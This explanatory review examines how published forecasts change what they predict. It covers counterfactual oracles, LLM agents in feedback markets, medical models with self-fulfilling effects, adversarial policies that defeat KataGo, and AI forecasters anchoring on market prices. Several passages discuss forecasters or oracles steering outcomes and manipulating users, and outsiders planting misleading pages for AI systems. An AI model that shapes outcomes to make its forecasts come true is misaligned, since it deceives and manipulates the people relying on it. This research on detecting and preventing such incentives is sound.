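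The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the truth. If they have different information, an expert's advantage may be larger for one policy than another, which would give the expert a reason to steer the city towards it. Hudson tested the method on small models with eight actions and eight outcomes, including pairs of forecasts that differed because random parts of the model were switched off. Models trained without competition became good at predicting the action the user took but worse at predicting the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. These experiments used artificial data, and the training deliberately let the models learn from their effect on the user's choice.

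### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward a forecaster only when its forecast has no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. A random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
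2. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens.
3. Only the hidden answers can earn anything, and a hidden answer can't affect the outcome.
4. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram that shows both the actual world, where people read the oracle's answer, and a world where they don't. The actual world doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

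Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after publication, was 10.5.

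Such forecasts work well as warnings, though an investor might find them useless. The oracle would predict an outbreak for the health office, because nobody vaccinates without a forecast. The office would then vaccinate people and prevent the outbreak.

The method needs questions whose answers a machine can check, and the correct answer must still come to light when the oracle's answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if doctors try the treatment even when they cannot see the oracle's forecast. People also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the oracle's planning model, so users always see them. The oracle's forecasts then depend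 on how well that model describes a world without the answer.

Agents who can work out a hidden forecast for themselves can still react to it. If a trader runs a copy of the oracle, the market can react to an unpublished forecast, and the oracle can again influence what it predicts. Conditional forecasts have the same weakness if such agents affect the outcome in ways other than the listed responses.

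### Learning what a forecast does

Judging a forecast by its consequences requires knowing the reaction function. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when it can be learned from past data. They consider a lender that charges higher interest to people it expects to default, where the higher interest makes default more likely.

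Suppose the lender has put the risk at 20% for every borrower of a certain type, and 20% have defaulted. The forecast may have had no effect, or the risk may be 10% plus half the forecast, which also comes to 20%. As with the bank analyst's forecasts, the data fit both explanations. If the lender had randomly assigned forecasts of 10% and 30%, the second explanation would predict default rates of 15% and 25%, and the lender could use the data to tell which explanation was right.

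Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, a forecast's effect on the outcome can't be identified when a fixed formula computes the forecast from a person's characteristics. Random variation in the forecasts can make the effect identifiable. So can forecasts that take only a few values, so that nearly identical people receive different ones, or a formula much more complicated than the direct relation between people's characteristics and the outcome. In each case the lender must have kept a record of its forecasts.

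### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

Even a forecaster that knows the reaction function and publishes only self-consistent forecasts may have several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of the bank in which a forecast p makes the chance of a run

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the forecaster announces a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the actual chance matches the announcement. The expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score does not favor the forecast that leaves the bank probably safe over the one that leaves it probably doomed. If the forecaster may also publish forecasts that differ from the chance they produce, it minimizes its expected penalty by announcing that a run is certain. The actual chance then becomes 94.6%, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054.

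Training the forecaster to ignore its own influence removes the incentive to cause a run, but whether the bank survives then depends on the initial forecast. A newspaper that starts at 55% and keeps refitting ends with an accurate forecast of 10%, while one that starts at 65% ends with a forecast of 90%, which is also accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a strictly proper scoring rule never gives the highest score to a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others, so the 60% forecast would not score highest under any such rule. An asymmetric rule can score 10% above 90%, but whoever chooses that rule must first decide that the bank should survive. Perdomo notes that a loss function can also include the outcome directly, which would make that decision explicit.

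## How strongly and in which direction people react to forecasts

Ignoring people's reactions to forecasts adds little to a learner's error if those reactions are weak. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated the added error when a change in the forecast moves the outcome by α times as much. Suppose a learner fits data from a period when a lender used one forecasting model, and the lender then switches to another. The learner's expected squared error rises by α²d², where d² is the average squared difference between the two models' forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.2, a reaction of strength 0.1 adds 0.0004 to the error, while one of strength 0.9 adds 0.032. The increase is the same whether outcomes move towards the forecast or away from it, but the direction affects how soon forecasters notice a mistake.

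### Two markets that differ in one sign

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment that gives the clearest evidence on direction. An earlier account, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), gives the details. In 2003 the researchers divided 78 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 rounds, everyone forecast the next price and earned more for more accurate forecasts. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other players' forecasts or the formula that set the price.

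Six of the markets imitated farming, where producers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down. The other seven imitated a stock market, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push it up. With f for the average forecast and ε for a small random shock, the prices were:

Producers' market: p = (20/21) × (123 − f) + ε

Investors' market: p = (20/21) × (f + 3) + ε

In both kinds of market, 60 is the only forecast that comes true if everyone makes it. Raising the average forecast by 1 lowers the price by 0.95 in the producers' markets and raises it by 0.95 in the investors' markets. In the producers' markets, the price usually settled near 60 within ten rounds. In most of the investors' markets it swung slowly around 60, and in two it stayed mostly above 60.

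The players' earnings help to explain the difference. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earned nothing. Suppose all six players forecast 70, and the random shock is zero:

| | Producers' market | Investors' market |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Error of the forecast | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Points earned | 0 | 1,294 |
| Average of the forecast and the price | 60.2 | 69.8 |

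The producers' advisers learn immediately that 70 was wrong, and if they next forecast the midpoint between 70 and the price, their new forecast is almost exactly 60. The investors' advisers have almost no reason to change their forecast. In the experiment, most of the investors' advisers were forecasting within 5% of the price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth in the producers' markets, but prices in the investors' markets were much further from 60.

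On average, players in the investors' markets also followed trends, expecting about two thirds of the last price change to continue, while those in the producers' markets ignored trends. If everyone in the investors' market expected the last change to repeat in full, the price would swing above and below 60 in cycles of about 29 rounds, each half as large as the one before. In the producers' market, the same habit would more than double the price's distance from 60 every round, so players would soon drop it.

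A learner looking for the simplest pattern would correctly conclude that the producers' price is 60 plus noise. In the investors' market, it would conclude that the next price will be close to the last one and will probably keep moving the same way. The learner would earn nearly the maximum with that forecast, as the players did, but it would not know that the asset was worth 60. Of the two reactions, only the self-defeating kind that Morgenstern feared led people quickly to the correct forecast.

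*Minimizing Errors or Surprises?* (2024) reports that in such experiments, the first kind of market typically converges quickly, while the second typically has lasting bubbles and crashes. But the researchers chose the strength of the reaction, so the experiments show the effects of a strong reaction but not how common such reactions are.

### Language models in the same markets

In 2024 del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes repeated the experiment with language models (*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, 2025). Each market had six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the producers' market, GPT-4 settled near 60 in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25. In the investors' market, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 soon settled a little above 60. Like the students, both models followed trends only in the investors' market.

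The result depended on how much of its earlier reasoning a model was given. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it was given only its last answer, even though it always had the full list of past prices. The models also differed less from one another than people do. One GPT-3.5 bubble stopped growing when a single copy lowered its forecast while writing that the price would rise, so the turning point was probably due to randomness in the model's output.

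*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) used a more volatile investors' market from a 2008 experiment, in which players forecast the price two rounds ahead. If everyone extends the last price change over both rounds, the swings no longer die out, and the price moves further and further from 60. In the 2008 experiment, five of the six human markets formed bubbles, in which prices could approach the limit of 1,000.

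Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of its own copies. Five formed bubbles, three stayed at or very near 60, and seven did neither. The three that stayed near 60 were among the more capable models, but so was o3, which formed a bubble every time. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a different kind of experiment, in which players trade an asset with a fixed final value of 14, and found that language models mostly kept prices near that value.

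A model's behaviour in a market of its own copies did not predict what happened when different models traded together. Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the models had formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but about half the mixed runs produced one. In six of those bubble runs, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm and the bubble came later. A learner that had watched only those 25 rounds would have found the rule "the price stays near 60" short and accurate, but the rule would have failed in the later rounds.

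They also placed a single Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model prone to bubbles. Gemini began by forecasting 60, which earned fewer points than it could have had, and soon switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points a round, more than its rivals, but made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, blended trend-following with caution. It earned only 320 points a round but calmed the market.

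### Songs with swapped popularity

Listeners can read a song's download count as a prediction of whether they will like it, though it is not strictly a forecast. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false counts could be self-fulfilling. In an online music market, 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. The researchers first recorded the songs' actual popularity, then inverted the ranking by swapping the counts of popular and unpopular songs, and let new participants continue from the false counts.

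For most songs, the false popularity was a self-fulfilling prophecy that became real over time. But the market as a whole did not stay inverted. Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that the better songs were still catching up when the experiment ended.

According to Van de Rijt, a bad option can keep its lead only if the next person takes it with a probability of at least s, the share of past choosers who took it. If the probability is lower, each new choice tends to pull the share down. This is the same comparison as in the square diagram for self-consistent forecasts, with past popularity in place of the forecast, so a false lead lasts only where the reaction function is on or above the diagonal.

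Suppose 15% of people would choose song A over song B without knowing what others chose, but by chance 95% of the first choosers took A. If people give equal weight to their own taste and to the count, the next person chooses A with probability 55%. This is below 95%, so A's share falls, and the only share that can last is 15%.

How long A keeps its majority depends heavily on how strongly the count influences people. If the accident covered the first 100 choices, A loses its majority after about 520 choices in total. If people instead give the count nine tenths of the weight, this takes about 390,000 choices. Someone observing the second market would probably see a bad song dominate for as long as they watched, even though its lead was shrinking.

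The same article reanalyses Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When everyone before them was wrong, 37% of the answers followed the group. When one earlier person had answered correctly, only 9% did. The reaction is abrupt, since one dissenter removed three quarters of the conformity. But it cannot sustain the error, because in both cases the share of answers that followed the group was far below the share of earlier people who had given the wrong answer.

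In all six earlier studies that van de Rijt reanalysed, the better option was becoming more popular. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option ended up with a stable majority in every trial.

A learner that fitted the simplest pattern to the early music data would have concluded that popular songs attract more downloads. This was true of most songs during the experiment, but the learner would have wrongly predicted whether the best songs would end up on top. It would have needed a long record or a separate measure of quality to discover the error. These results apply only where popularity doesn't change what an option is worth. A song sounds the same however many people download it, but a depositor at Merton's bank loses money if everyone else withdraws.

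### Election odds and turnout

Election forecasters used to report mainly each candidate's expected share of the vote. Many now publish a probability of winning, which looks much more lopsided. If a forecast puts a candidate at 53% of the vote with a standard error of 3 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. In experiments, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (*Projecting Confidence*, 2021) found that such probabilities make people more certain of the result, confuse many of them and reduce turnout.

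The evidence on turnout comes from an economic game, according to a summary by the Pew Research Center. Players voted less when the forecast gave one side a very high or very low chance of winning. A game can isolate the effect of the forecast, but it leaves out the party loyalty, habit and duty that bring many people to the polls, so it cannot show how many people a real forecast keeps from voting.

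Whether lower turnout fulfils or defeats a forecast depends on which voters stay home. Suppose 52% of voters support the favourite, 48% support the underdog, and 60% of each group would normally vote. If a forecast giving the favourite an 84% chance of winning makes only the favourite's supporters complacent, and their turnout drops to 55%, the underdog wins narrowly. If it discourages only the underdog's supporters, the favourite wins more easily. If turnout falls equally in both groups, the favourite's share of the vote stays the same.

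The simplest pattern in past elections is that candidates with a given poll lead win a given share of the time. A learner that relied on this pattern would be right in the third case, and in the other two unless the race was close. Elections are rare, so it would take a long time to tell the cases apart from the learner's record.

### Formulas and predictors that traders read

Financial markets offer evidence from outside the laboratory, because traders can act on the price patterns that researchers publish. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff collected 97 characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would do well. Compared with the years each original study covered, the average return from trading on these characteristics was 26% lower between the end of the study's sample and its publication,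 and 58% lower after publication.

The first drop came before publication, so it cannot be a reaction to the published article. Some of it probably arose because researchers who test many patterns tend to publish those that look good by luck. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who had learned about the pattern from the research. A pattern that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned about 0.74% a month between the end of that sample and publication, and 0.42% afterward.

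Later work has questioned whether publication causes these patterns to weaken. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, examined 241 such patterns in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Traders elsewhere could read the same journals, so either they did not act on the findings or something particular to the American market, such as cheaper trading, caused much of the decline there.

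A learner that expected the original pattern to continue unchanged would have predicted its direction correctly but not its size. A simplicity prior gives some protection against patterns that arose by chance, because under it a more complex rule needs more evidence. It gives no protection against the effect of publication, because that effect is absent from all the data before the publication date.

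For a time, option prices moved towards the values that a formula predicted. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a formula for its value, just as a large options exchange opened in Chicago. *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) traces what followed. At first the formula fitted prices only roughly. Prices moved closer to it as traders began to carry sheets of its values onto the floor and trade on the differences between those values and market prices. The fit worsened again after the stock market crash of October 1987, because traders started to charge more for protection against a large fall than the formula implied.

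The Black-Scholes formula for option prices is short, and a learner in the early 1980s would have had excellent evidence that it predicted prices well. But the learner would have been wrong to conclude from this fit that the formula had always described the market. MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula succeeded partly because people used it and partly because the market came to resemble its assumptions, for example as trading became cheaper. Their evidence is historical, and there is no Chicago options market without the formula to compare against, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

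### Accurate medical predictions that cause harm

In medicine, a forecast often affects the outcome by changing a doctor's decision. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in a review called *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will return soon after discharge so that staff can follow up and prevent it, which makes the forecast wrong. The other predicts death, and a high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the forecast come true.

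Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that a model of the second kind can harm patients and still pass a standard test of accuracy afterwards. In an invented example, a hospital treats 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second die within a year, and a model learns these risks. Because the treatment is burdensome, the hospital then withholds it from patients whose predicted risk is above one half. Without it, 80 of the first group die.

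The usual test measures how often the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, with ties counting as half. The model's score rose from 71% before the new policy to 80% after it, even though the policy caused 20 more deaths.

"Fast-growing tumours are usually fatal" is the simplest pattern in the data, and it is true under both policies. But it leaves out that treatment saved a fifth of these patients. Once the hospital stops treating them, new data can no longer show this, and a model retrained on those data would raise its estimate of their risk to 80% and support the policy even more strongly.

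A calibration check would catch the change at first, since the model forecast 60% and 80% died. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. A hospital should therefore expect a useful model's calibration to shift, and has to find out whether it shifted because patients did better or because they did worse. These theorems establish that such harm is possible and hard to see, but not how many hospital models cause it.

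### When reactions settle

The strength of a reaction does not by itself determine whether prices or choices settle. The producers' and investors' markets reacted equally strongly, and in both, a forecaster who simply repeated the last price would have approached 60, taking about 47 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. People did much better than that in the producers' market and often worse in the investors' market, because their mistakes were penalized heavily in the first and hardly at all in the second.

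Reactions settled quickly where a wrong forecast soon produced a visible error, as it did for the producers. They also settled, though sometimes slowly, where people had some independent sense of what was good, as with the songs. They were least stable where forecasters had only each other to go by and all extended the same recent trend. Disagreement can help in that case. Evans and colleagues (2022) found in a laboratory asset market that prices were steadier and closer to the asset's value when traders planned further ahead, because their forecasts of the distant future differed too much to settle on one wrong price. Variety alone is not a reliable safeguard, however, since the mixed markets of six different language models formed bubbles about half the time.

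In the unstable cases, a learner with a simplicity prior eventually gets evidence of its mistake, because a bursting bubble produces a large and obvious error. The hospital's forecasts, however, would settle after one round of retraining and would then be accurate, stable and harmful. The hospital would discover the mistake only by treating some of the patients for whom the model had predicted a poor outcome.

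## Whether AI systems are anticipated by others and move what they forecast

Anyone with a copy of an AI system can see how it reacts to a situation, restore it to its earlier state and try something else, which nobody can do with a bank's depositors to find out when they would panic. Such testing should make AI systems unusually easy to anticipate, and the best evidence that it does comes from the board game Go. There is much less evidence on whether AI forecasters change the events they forecast, although by late 2026 they forecast about as well as the best human forecasters.

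### Beating a stronger player by studying it

KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network solely to beat it. The network started with random parameters, played against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

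Amateurs beat the attacker at Go. It wins by luring KataGo into one particular blunder, in which KataGo builds a large ring of stones and fails to protect it from capture. As with the alternating bits in Putnam's proof, a strategy fitted to one learner can be easy for others to defeat.

The attacker used less computation to predict KataGo's moves than KataGo used to choose them. It searched 600 steps of look-ahead per move, and for KataGo's turns within that search, it ran KataGo's network without further search. KataGo used 4,096 steps per move in one of the main tests. Predicting a simplified KataGo, one that did no search, was enough for the attack to succeed.

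An earlier attacker, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the new attacker they trained against the repaired program discovered the ring.

### Attempts at defence

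From December 2022, KataGo's regular training included positions based on the ring attack. The updated program defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against it. They also built a version of KataGo that went through nine rounds of training, each against the latest attacker, while the attacker in turn trained against the latest KataGo. These are some of the results, together with the original attack:

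| Version of KataGo | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Under 14% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The other attackers in the table all used rings. Human players find the rings much alike and equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo against one kind did not reliably help it defend against the next.

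Searching further helps KataGo against some attackers. One attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps but only 4% when it searched 4,096, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. *Beyond the Board* reports that another beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer then added positions from that attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps.

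They also replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and rings still beat it. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never meets an opponent with different habits. Its rule for judging whether stones are safe could then be wrong about rings and still fit nearly every game it had seen. A preference for short rules would not correct this, because the correct rule might be longer and the games would contain almost no evidence for it.

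The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they do not show how vulnerable the current one is. Neither does KataGo's defeat in July 2026 by Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin won two games out of three, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*), but started with a two-stone advantage. This handicap was worth 18.5 points at the start of the last game. Shin played steadily and won by 11.5, so KataGo had made up 7 points.

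### What a copy gives away

Without a copy, an opponent can learn about a program only from its behaviour. A Go board has 361 points, so one move carries at most about 8.5 bits of information, and 150 moves carry at most about 1,300. If a program takes 10 billion bits to describe, an opponent would need nearly eight million games to reconstruct it. Someone who downloads the program has all 10 billion bits before the first move. Defeating the program then takes only a few extra bits to specify how to use the copy, so a complicated program is no safer than a simple one.

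The opponent doesn't need to read the program's parameters. Wang and colleagues only ran KataGo's network on positions they chose. Customers who buy access to a model have some of the same power, since they can test it on a situation as often as they can afford. But they may not be able to see the company's hidden instructions to the model or the record of the model's dealings with other people.

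Secrecy gives little protection if the weakness has a short description. To beat a program, an opponent only needs to know one mistake that it makes reliably, and describing that mistake may take far fewer bits than describing the program. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman programs that the attacker had never trained on. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five, among them Leela Zero and FineArt. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

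### Language models in repeated games

Because a language model's choices are partly random, an opponent with a copy of the model can learn the odds of each move but not the move itself. In matching pennies, knowing the odds gives the opponent no advantage if the model shows heads half the time, but if it shows heads 60% of the time, the opponent can win 60% of the rounds. Running the copy 1,000 times in the same situation gives an estimate of the odds to within about 3 percentage points.

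In the repeated-game experiments that Kang reviews, language models often cooperate and return favours, but a different opponent or a small change in the instructions can end the cooperation. In some simulated markets, models kept prices above the competitive level, though this also depended on the wording of their instructions and on whether they could communicate. A model may therefore be hard to predict for someone who has not seen its instructions. An opponent with a copy of the model and its instructions can test the effect of such changes in advance, and an opponent who can influence the wording can choose a version that benefits them.

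An opponent can predict a model more reliably by watching its moves or running a copy of it than by asking it what it expects. Kang cites work by Yamin and colleagues, who found that models' stated probabilities do not fit the decisions they then make.

Most of these experiments test whether models cooperate or reach an equilibrium, not how easily others can predict them. A direct test would give one forecaster only the record of past moves, give another a copy of the model, and compare their log losses on the next move. It would also have to measure how well the model predicts each forecaster. The Go results show how easily others can predict one family of programs in one game, and extending their percentages to language models would be a guess.

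### AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

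When Harford (2026) compared forecasting scores in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the typical superforecaster and the best AI system were still almost equal, at 68.9 and 68.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not would score 68.9, so both people and machines remain far from certainty.

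Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally do better in teams, and hardly updated their answers. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

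The objection is weaker for the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described both it and ForecastBench as contests in which AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans. General-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Which questions a forecast could influence

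These contests compare forecasts with what happened, so a forecast that helped cause the outcome would get the same credit as one that only predicted it. How much this matters depends on the question. Good Judgment quotes two from ForecastBench's market category: whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A forecast can't change a month's weather, and an AI system's forecast is unlikely to affect how many goals a footballer scores. A high score on such questions is therefore good evidence of forecasting skill, but it doesn't show whether people react to the forecasts.

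ForecastBench also includes questions about share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Traders can react to a share price forecast within seconds. A warning of conflict might turn out wrong if governments acted on it to prevent the fighting. A forecast of recession could make investors and firms more cautious and so help cause a recession. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this last example in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They treat self-fulfilling AI forecasts as a risk that researchers still have to investigate, and do not estimate its size.

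Some outcomes depend almost entirely on whether people think an effort is worth making. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander's movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty. If donors had believed the forecasts and stopped giving, the treaty would have become less likely and the forecasts would have looked even more accurate. Alexander reported an "uh oh" moment but did not give up, so in this case the forecasts had little effect.

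As more people use AI forecasts, the combined reaction to them could grow even if each reader responds only slightly. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while one AI forecast in Alexander's test cost $8 and took five minutes. Different systems may also give similar answers, as when two of them put the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040 at 7% and 8.8%. Many people who consult such systems about the same decision could then act the same way, like the drivers who all take the recommended road.

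Researchers could use random variation to detect these effects, as with the lender's forecasts of default. They would show forecasts to some randomly chosen groups of decision makers and withhold them from others.

### Forecasts that come from prices and move them

When ForecastBench puts a market question to an AI system, it usually includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line*, published under a pseudonym (Dominus, 2026), counts how many forecasters improved on the price they were shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

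ForecastBench also ran some of its own models with and without the price. On market questions they scored 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters both scored several points higher than that, but chance could explain their lead once all 527 tests are taken into account. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove the forecaster copied it.

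Relying on the price is sensible for a single forecaster, because the price sums up what many people know, but it becomes a problem if traders rely on the forecaster in return. Suppose the evidence points to a 70% chance, the price stands at 50%, and an AI system gives nine tenths of the weight to the price and one tenth to the evidence. If traders then move the price to the AI's forecast, it rises to 52%, and it takes seven rounds to cover half the distance to 70%. If the AI copies the price exactly, the price never moves. The price can then stay wrong even though everyone's forecast agrees with the next price, as in the laboratory market where investors had only each other's expectations to go by.

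In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market prices. This suggests that market prices influence AI forecasts, which is the first half of the loop. The test does not address whether traders rely on such systems enough to complete the loop.

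Outsiders can also influence a forecaster that relies on prices. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could distort a market or publish misleading web pages because an AI system will read them. The manipulator would have to guess the system's sources correctly but wouldn't need a copy of the system. But distorting a large market may be expensive, and Lee and colleagues mention reports that attempts to manipulate election odds on the betting site Polymarket failed.

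When an AI trades on its forecasts, it changes the price even if it has no effect on the event. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 60%. An AI that recognises this buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Its forecast of the event is as accurate as before, but the rule "contracts like this are 10 cents too cheap" no longer holds.

One founder told Alexander, according to Astral Codex Ten, that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. At the same growth rate, another seven months would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder did not expect a repeat, because the system had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest. This fits the way stock-market patterns weaken after they are published, but it is one person's account,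 and it doesn't separate the effect of rival AIs from the limits of a small market. Measuring the effect of rival AIs would require comparing returns on the same signal as more traders adopted language models, while accounting for changes in trading costs and market size.

### Conditional and causal questions

Anyone using a forecast to choose an action needs to know what would happen under each option. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, about a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute was working on a new benchmark.

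Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may mislead. Alexander's example is whether the American economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. A bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats to win and continue into 2027. With invented numbers, and a bad and a good economy in 2026 equally likely, the problem looks like this:

| Economy in 2026 | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
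|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win and 33% if they lose, even though the election has no effect on the economy. Asking for a separate forecast for each state of the economy in 2026 removes the false effect. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people about but practical with an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, but no studies show how well it works. The method fails if the list omits a factor that affects both the choice and the outcome.

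The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test AI forecasts because nobody can check a causal forecast in real life by rerunning an election. Researchers can save a game and play on from that point many times to see how often each outcome occurs, then go back, change one decision and repeat the process. The difference between the two sets of outcomes is the effect of the decision. Researchers can then score an AI's conditional and causal forecasts against known answers.

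Alexander's article gives the method but no results. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, so the most useful finding would be how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. Replaying a saved game shows only how other players respond to a decision. To learn how they respond to a forecast, the researchers would have to show the players the forecast.

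### Plans that others can see coming

A planner has to predict how others will respond to its plan, and KataGo's losses show what can happen when that prediction is wrong. When KataGo looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, as if it were playing itself. The attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so only the attacker had the right model of its opponent. Giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search as in the 4,096-step test reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%.

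Planners that learn from past behaviour face a similar problem outside games. Suppose an AI agent sets a shop's price for headphones that cost the shop $60 a pair. At the usual price of $100, the shop sells 100 pairs a week and makes a profit of $4,000. During several one-week sales at $90, it sold 150 pairs a week and made $4,500, so the agent plans to make the lower price permanent. A rival shop ignored the short sales, but if it matches a permanent cut, the agent's shop will sell only 105 pairs a week and make $3,150.

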